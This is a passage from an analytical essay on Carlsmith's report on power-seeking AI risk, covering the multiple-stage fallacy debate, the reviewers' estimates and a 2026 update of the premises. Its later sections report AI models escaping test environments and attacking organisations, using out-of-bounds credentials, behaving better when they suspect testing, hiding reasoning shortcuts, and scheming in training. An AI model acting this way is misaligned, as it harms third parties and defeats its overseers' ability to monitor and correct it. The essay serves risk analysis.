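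Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate how likely cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Kaufman replied, in a note added to Yudkowsky's post, that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This suggests that skilled people can make it work on short-range questions, where they soon learn whether they were right, but they get no such feedback on questions about 2070.

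In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares worried that this fallacy explained most of Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, but this is weak evidence of the fallacy because his credences run from 40% to 95% and he gives separate reasons for each.

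Soares's own numbers are better evidence of the bias. He gave the premises in the three-premise version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six premises multiply to 69%. Although he knew about the bias and was guarding against it, the longer list still lowered his estimate by eight percentage points.

He also argued for more confidence in the later steps. The future usually surprises people, so if it follows the first two stages of a story written in advance, the writer probably understood something, and the remaining stages deserve more credence. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested some factors that might link his premises, such as a very rapid rise in AI capabilities or general incompetence in civilisation's response. But he saw no obvious link between how hard alignment is and how soon APS systems arrive. To the extent that he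 is right, the careless-or-careful example overstates the problem.

Carlsmith defended the method mainly by arguing that some arguments need many things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. Compressing such a story into one or two claims hides how much has to happen, and people tend to overestimate the probability of detailed stories. He thought the AI argument needed at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

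Carlsmith's appendix contains a version of the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible by 2070, 35% to aligned ones being much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still tempting to deploy, and 20% to the misaligned ones causing an existential catastrophe by disempowering humanity. The 35% is lower than his original 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. The product is again about 5%.

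The last of these three figures, 20%, is lower than the product of Carlsmith's original figures for the premises it replaces (high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe), which is about 25%. It should have been higher if splitting the argument had lowered his total. But this is a poor test, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six premises when he wrote the short version, and he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions.

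### Is it survival that needs many things to go right?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome with several requirements. In Carlsmith's version, six things must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. As an illustration, Soares supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is competent about alignment. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these requirements give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These weren't his real estimates, but they show how moderate uncertainty about each requirement can make catastrophe likely.

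In the appendix, Carlsmith also restates his argument in terms of things going well, and estimates a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. As Soares pointed out, this doesn't answer the objection, because any one of the good outcomes is still enough to prevent catastrophe. Carlsmith said he had included it for a different reason, to counter the feeling that it is more virtuous to give low probabilities to whatever claim is being discussed.

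Carlsmith replied that Soares's illustration depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The bypass problem therefore also applies to estimates of survival. If Soares's three conditions would be enough for survival but aren't all necessary, then 22.5% is a minimum for survival, just as 5% is a minimum for catastrophe. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers could conclude only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%.

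Lifland made a related objection in his review. He thought people should reason about AI the way players reason in a strategy board game, by looking for positions from which they can expect to win. One such position might be a world where the leading developers have agreed to slow down, weaker AI systems help police dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research gets done. He thought readers should ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys an AI system that would overpower humanity. Carlsmith's premises, in his view, lead them to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it would do so.

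This matters because the risk grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. Carlsmith's wording allows for this, since it requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, but readers have to combine the developers' risks themselves. Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state like the one Lifland described, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would be too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI.

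The workshop participants thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that switching to one where survival needs everything to go right would not fix the problem. The pessimists' version can be abused in the same way. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points out that a program that generates pictures has to get many things right, including which compositions and colour combinations are pleasing. Anyone who treated these as independent problems would have concluded that such programs were impossible, but they exist, because the problems aren't independent. Soares's three conditions may not be independent either, since a society that managed to gain 20 years would probably also have a more competent research culture.

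In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne do start from survival, describing four ways it might happen: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable systems that would. Catastrophe still requires all four to fail, so the arithmetic works like Carlsmith's. If each story has an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Soares could object to this estimate in the same way.

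In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) compares this model to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm gets through only if every layer of protection has a hole. He argues that someone who doesn't know how well any layer works should end up with a higher probability of doom than first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and takes the paper as a reminder of the limits of such "linear" models.

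### Do people's totals match their premises?

One way to look for bias is to compare each reviewer's stated total with the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Ten of the twelve public reviewers gave all six probabilities. Eight of them stated totals within a percentage point of the product, which suggests that they simply multiplied. Only Soares and Kokotajlo stated totals well above their products, and both had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection.

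| | Product of the six figures | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 69% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (medians) | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's 21-point gap may partly reflect catastrophes that don't require all six premises to be true, in addition to a correction for bias. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for Carlsmith's six premises together and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

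In the superforecasters' final forecasts, the median stated total is five times the product of the median probabilities for the premises. This isn't necessarily another sign of bias, because medians need not multiply even if every forecaster's arithmetic is perfect. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 100%, a second gives 100% and 20%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The forecasters' own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. The product of the medians can also be larger than the median total, as in 2022, when it was three times as large.

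The superforecasters' questionnaire addressed the fallacy directly. As Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, it included an extra question on whether the product of their probabilities on the premises differed much from the probability they would have given without the premises, and in which direction. Most of their stated totals were close to their products, with some striking exceptions. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but his or her stated total was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, against a stated 5%. A third's multiply to 16%, against a lower stated total of 12%.

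These comparisons can't show how large the bias is. If people calculate their total by multiplying their probabilities for the premises, the total will match the product however biased those probabilities are. A better test would randomly assign people to two groups, asking one about the six premises and the other only the final question. Neither of Open Philanthropy's exercises used this design.

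### Averages and simulations

The reviewers' totals vary so widely that the choice of average matters a great deal. If "above 77%" counts as 77% and "below 0.001%" as 0.001%, the twelve totals have a median of 2.75% and a mean of about 17%. The median better describes a typical reviewer. The mean makes more sense for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right and has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, because even a small chance that Soares is right matters a lot to that decision. But Soares and Kokotajlo account for most of the mean, which falls to about 6% without them. The reviewers also weren't a representative sample.

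Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 1.3% here. This method is very sensitive to how small the smallest estimates are. If Thorstad had said 0.02% instead of 0.00002%, the result would rise to about 2.2%, while the median would stay the same and the mean would hardly change.

Simulation is another way to handle disagreement. A program picks a probability for each premise from a range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. Carlsmith tried a rough version, which narrowed the range of his totals somewhat, but he noted that it missed some of the correlations.

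An entrant to the Future Fund's essay contest on AI surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions that followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline. The respondents' answers implied a risk in the tens of per cent, but the entrant's simulation gave a best estimate of 1.6% and a better-than-even chance that the true risk was below 3%. According to the entrant, the simulated risk was lower because a chain of uncertain steps usually contains at least one low value, which is enough to make the product small.

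That is true of the typical run, but it isn't a good reason to lower one's overall probability. If a program picks 10% or 90% with equal chance for each step in the careless-or-careful example, and picks separately each time, the median product is 0.07%. The mean is 1.6%, the same as multiplying six probabilities of 50%. Whenever the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so simulation can't reduce it. The contest entry got its low headline figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds. If the six steps are instead all careless or all careful together, the mean is 27%, so drawing each premise separately repeats the error Yudkowsky warned about.

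The survey itself was more informative. The 14 self-described experts differed from the other respondents mainly on whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had already gained some powerful resource. The experts put the chance of failure at about 75%, and the others put it at about 50%. This question is close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, and the entrant argued that it deserved much more research than the overall probability of catastrophe.

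## How the report was used and how its premises stand in 2026

Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy wanted people who didn't trust the organisation to be able to follow its reasoning about AI and say where it went wrong. Carlsmith recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team partly followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed estimates of how much good anti-malarial bednets do. The team didn't expect most readers to engage in that much depth, but several people did so with this report.

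Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote down his own probabilities for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's, and his implied a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Shah said he had probably set the figure for high-impact failures too low, and that raising it would bring his total to about 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but thought the difference between their totals was tiny compared with the uncertainty in both.

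The forecasting group Samotsvety, which the reviewer Eli Lifland helped to found, discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, and many gave 10% or more, though Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism. In 2022, eleven of them forecast the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before APS systems. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%, with a combined figure of 25%. The combined figure was 14% for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, before they joined the group.

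Even 14% is far above the 1% from Good Judgment's superforecasters. The later deadline explains some of the gap, and the kind of person who joins a group like Samotsvety may explain more of it. Lifland published no forecasts from before the meetings, so it isn't clear how much the report changed anyone's mind.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, used the report as a framework for sorting evidence. An appendix matches Carlsmith's premises to the claims she reviewed, but those claims leave out some of his conditions, including incentives and the trillion-dollar threshold. Where Carlsmith says that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, she asks only whether some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. Evidence for her claim therefore does not always support his. For example, she cites a healthcare program that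 predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the program rated them as healthier than they were. This is a harmful error in a deployed system's objective, but it involves no power-seeking.

The 2025 book version drew a reply arguing that the APS definition is too demanding, because a person who wants power can do the planning for a very capable AI system that makes no plans of its own. For example, the people who directed Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied the goals that the worm lacked. This is a good reason to think the total risk from AI is higher than the risk Carlsmith estimated, but it doesn't affect his estimate, which leaves out deliberate misuse.

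In these examples, people who already took the subject seriously used the report's terms as a shared vocabulary. Samotsvety, for instance, used "APS-AI" in a forecasting question. None of the examples shows that the report changed a grant, a law or a company's policy.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gave no reason for going above 10%, but he explained the change a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had put 65% on APS systems being feasible by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe, which implied that he would be about 92% confident that things would be fine if such systems did arrive. Soon after releasing the report, he realised that he expected to be "more than 8% scared" when faced with machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

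So the change came mostly from checking his numbers against each other, not from new evidence. In the 2022 note, he did not identify which premises had changed. If he kept 65% for timelines, a total above 10% means a risk above 15% once APS systems are feasible, so the increase must have come from the later premises.

The essay sets this in a more general argument about changing one's mind. People can often predict which way new evidence will move them. For example, someone in a boat might think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. They also know that if there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They should put their risk of death at 8% now but expect to put it at 10% after a mile, because they will probably find no sign and still won't know how big the waterfall is. Such predictable changes are limited,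 though, because the average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal their present one. Someone who puts a risk at 5% can't also think they will probably put it at 10% or more later, because that alone would bring the average above 5%.

This rule most constrains people who give very low numbers. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% allows at most a 0.01% chance that he will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. He could accept that, and Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now considers his old figure too generous. But anyone who gives a figure that low and can easily imagine worrying later has made a mistake somewhere.

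Fear isn't always informative. Someone with a flying phobia knows that the plane will seem more dangerous once they are on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash in advance. Carlsmith grants this, but says he trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more by then. That seems reasonable for him, but it gives readers who don't expect to be frightened little reason to change their minds.

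His next long report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), examines one part of the alignment premise, the possibility that a system behaves well in training to gain power later. He considered a model somewhat better than humans, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, trained by the standard methods of the time on long real-world tasks. He gave a 25% chance that this kind of scheming would be a substantial part of why it performed well. This estimate can't replace the 40% he gave the alignment premise, because systems can also seek power without having schemed in training, and a developer might catch a schemer before deploying it.

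In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He said then that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, which could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gave no date. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and the work had made him more pessimistic. He summarised the plan as getting lucky or having weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan, and that in a wiser world none of them would be allowed to go ahead. He also acknowledged that a salary and shares might distort his views, so if he later lowers his estimate, such bias could be part of the reason.

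### Have APS systems arrived?

The "advanced capability" part of the definition appears to be satisfied. Scientific research is one of Carlsmith's examples of tasks that bring power. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with Claude. AI agents can now break into the computers of real organisations.

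AI agents also show agentic planning. They often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they choose the intermediate steps themselves. As recently as 2023, one researcher told Hadshar that pursuing goals might come less naturally to language models.

Strategic awareness is harder to judge. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That is awareness of its own situation, but strategic awareness also means understanding what power would bring and using that understanding to make plans. Current models can explain very well what would happen if an AI stopped people from switching it off, but it is much less clear how far this knowledge guides what they do when nobody has asked about it.

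The timelines premise is only that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, so assessing it doesn't require an answer to that. Most of the definition has been met 44 years early, so a probability much below 100% is hard to defend, barring some other disaster or a very long halt to AI development.

Some of the original reviewers have changed their forecasts a great deal. When Aschenbrenner reviewed the report, he gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070. By 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, he thought it strikingly plausible that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who already leaned towards early dates, now work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its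 human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless people deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of help from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

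These forecasts depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. But an error of several years would hardly affect a premise with a deadline of 2070.

Carlsmith's main doubt about the incentives premise was that people might get by with collections of narrow tools. Companies have since deployed planning agents on a large scale, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In some areas, people may still prefer to give AI short tasks and supervise it closely, but the premise requires only strong incentives to build planning agents somewhere.

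### Failures so far, and the trillion-dollar threshold

In 2023 Hadshar found no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported that the European Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

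These incidents resemble Carlsmith's example of a system that breaks into other computers to do its job better. Whether they count as misaligned power-seeking depends on why the agents did it. An agent may have attacked a real company because it mistakenly thought the company was part of the exercise. If it knew the target was real and attacked anyway because the access was useful, that is much closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. Neither case requires the agent to want power for its own sake or to have any plan beyond its current task.

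The four breaches fall far short of the high-impact failures premise. Even if each had cost a billion dollars, the total would be 0.4% of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. The premise also concerns deployed systems, and these agents were being tested. An escape from a test is among the catastrophes that Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes, and for which he would have added a percentage point or two. AI companies now run powerful agents internally before release, so that addition looks small.

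The incidents fit Carlsmith's description of a warning shot, since one of his examples was a laboratory catching a system as it tried to break out of a test environment. They don't refute Soares, who doubted that there would be many warning shots that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage without ending humanity. The response so far doesn't strongly support either optimists or pessimists. The Commission has had the power to fine AI companies since August, and it asked both companies for information in October. In December it was still assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

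Published alignment tests give some evidence about how hard it is to build a practically PS-aligned system. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment to see whether they would use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in about 3% of scenarios, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The size of the drop suggests that developers can train away much of this behaviour, which was one of Carlsmith's reasons for putting the alignment premise below 50%.

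But this model often suspects that it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does. Google described another difficulty in October 2026. During one training run, it accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11% to 36%. This closely resembles Carlsmith's worry that developers who punish lying will teach a system to tell only the lies they can't detect, though taking a shortcut is much less serious than seeking power.

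On balance, the evidence makes it harder to hold that the alignment premise is almost certainly false, as Thorstad's 0.1% estimate implies. Models behave in unintended ways that their developers didn't catch in time, and companies deploy similar models anyway because they are so useful. But the evidence doesn't establish that the premise is true. That depends on whether safe systems will remain *much* harder to build than unsafe ones once systems are far more capable. A failure rate of a few percent in a test of today's models doesn't settle this, because further training might eliminate the remaining failures or might be unable to.

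### What could count as evidence on the last two premises?

Nobody can observe a permanent loss of human power and then revise a forecast. Its absence so far is also nearly worthless as evidence, because Soares and Thorstad would both have predicted no such loss by 2026.

Some indirect evidence is available from how long rogue agents operate before anyone notices, whether people can shut down every copy, whether defensive AI systems stop attacks by other AI systems, and whether the same kind of failure recurs after developers say they have fixed it. Good results on all of these would favour Aschenbrenner's view that people and rival systems can contain a misaligned AI, but they would come from systems too weak to win. A more capable system might wait until it expected to succeed, in which case people could learn little about it from a long run of successful containment. Carlsmith's essay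 allows for dangers that give little warning of this kind, but it also criticises people who count early evidence in their favour but dismiss its absence.

The catastrophe premise is even harder to assess. Evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, or what they would value if nobody could correct them, might change estimates of how bad an AI takeover would be. But a system's stated values are weak evidence if it has reason to hide its real ones, and no experiment can settle how much a future run by contented machines would be worth. The superforecasters' 40% and Carlsmith's 95% could both be consistent with everything that has happened since 2021.

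### Updating the 2021 numbers

Suppose the first two premises are now certain, and Carlsmith's other credences stay where they were. The calculation becomes

1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

If the first two premises are taken as true, the estimated risk nearly doubles from 5.1%, even without new evidence about alignment. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that both were true at 52%, so he should have expected this increase with about even odds.

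The same change has very different effects on the reviewers:

| | Product of original figures | With timelines and incentives certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 69% | 81% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Wallace (disempowerment only) | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace's total rises most, and if his other figures stay the same, it should now be more than twice what Carlsmith's was. Thorstad's total is about seven times higher than before but still negligible. The arrival of very capable AI has therefore settled little of the disagreement between those with the highest and lowest estimates in the table.

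The 9.9% figure is not Carlsmith's estimate for 2026, because his 40% for the alignment premise averaged over all the dates by 2070 when APS systems might become feasible. For example, if he had thought the premise was 60% likely given an early arrival and 33% likely given a later one, and had put the chance of an early arrival at one in four, his average would be 40%. On learning that the arrival was early, he should use 60%, which would raise the total to 14.8%.

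There are good reasons to think early arrival is worse. It leaves less time for alignment research, and systems that appear in the 2020s have more than 40 years to cause a catastrophe before the 2070 deadline, compared with ten for systems that appear in 2060. But early arrival could also help. Researchers can study the actual systems rather than guess about them, and today's models learn from human writing and understand what people want far better than many expected in 2021. Only a few organisations can build the most capable systems so far, which makes an agreement between them easier.

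Warning shots can also raise or lower the estimate. If the 60% for alignment is kept and the incidents of 2026 lead governments and companies to respond well enough to halve the disempowerment figure to 20%, the total falls to 7.4%, lower than it was before the adjustment for early arrival. If people see the warnings and carry on much as before, the disempowerment figure might instead be 60%, which would make the total 22%.
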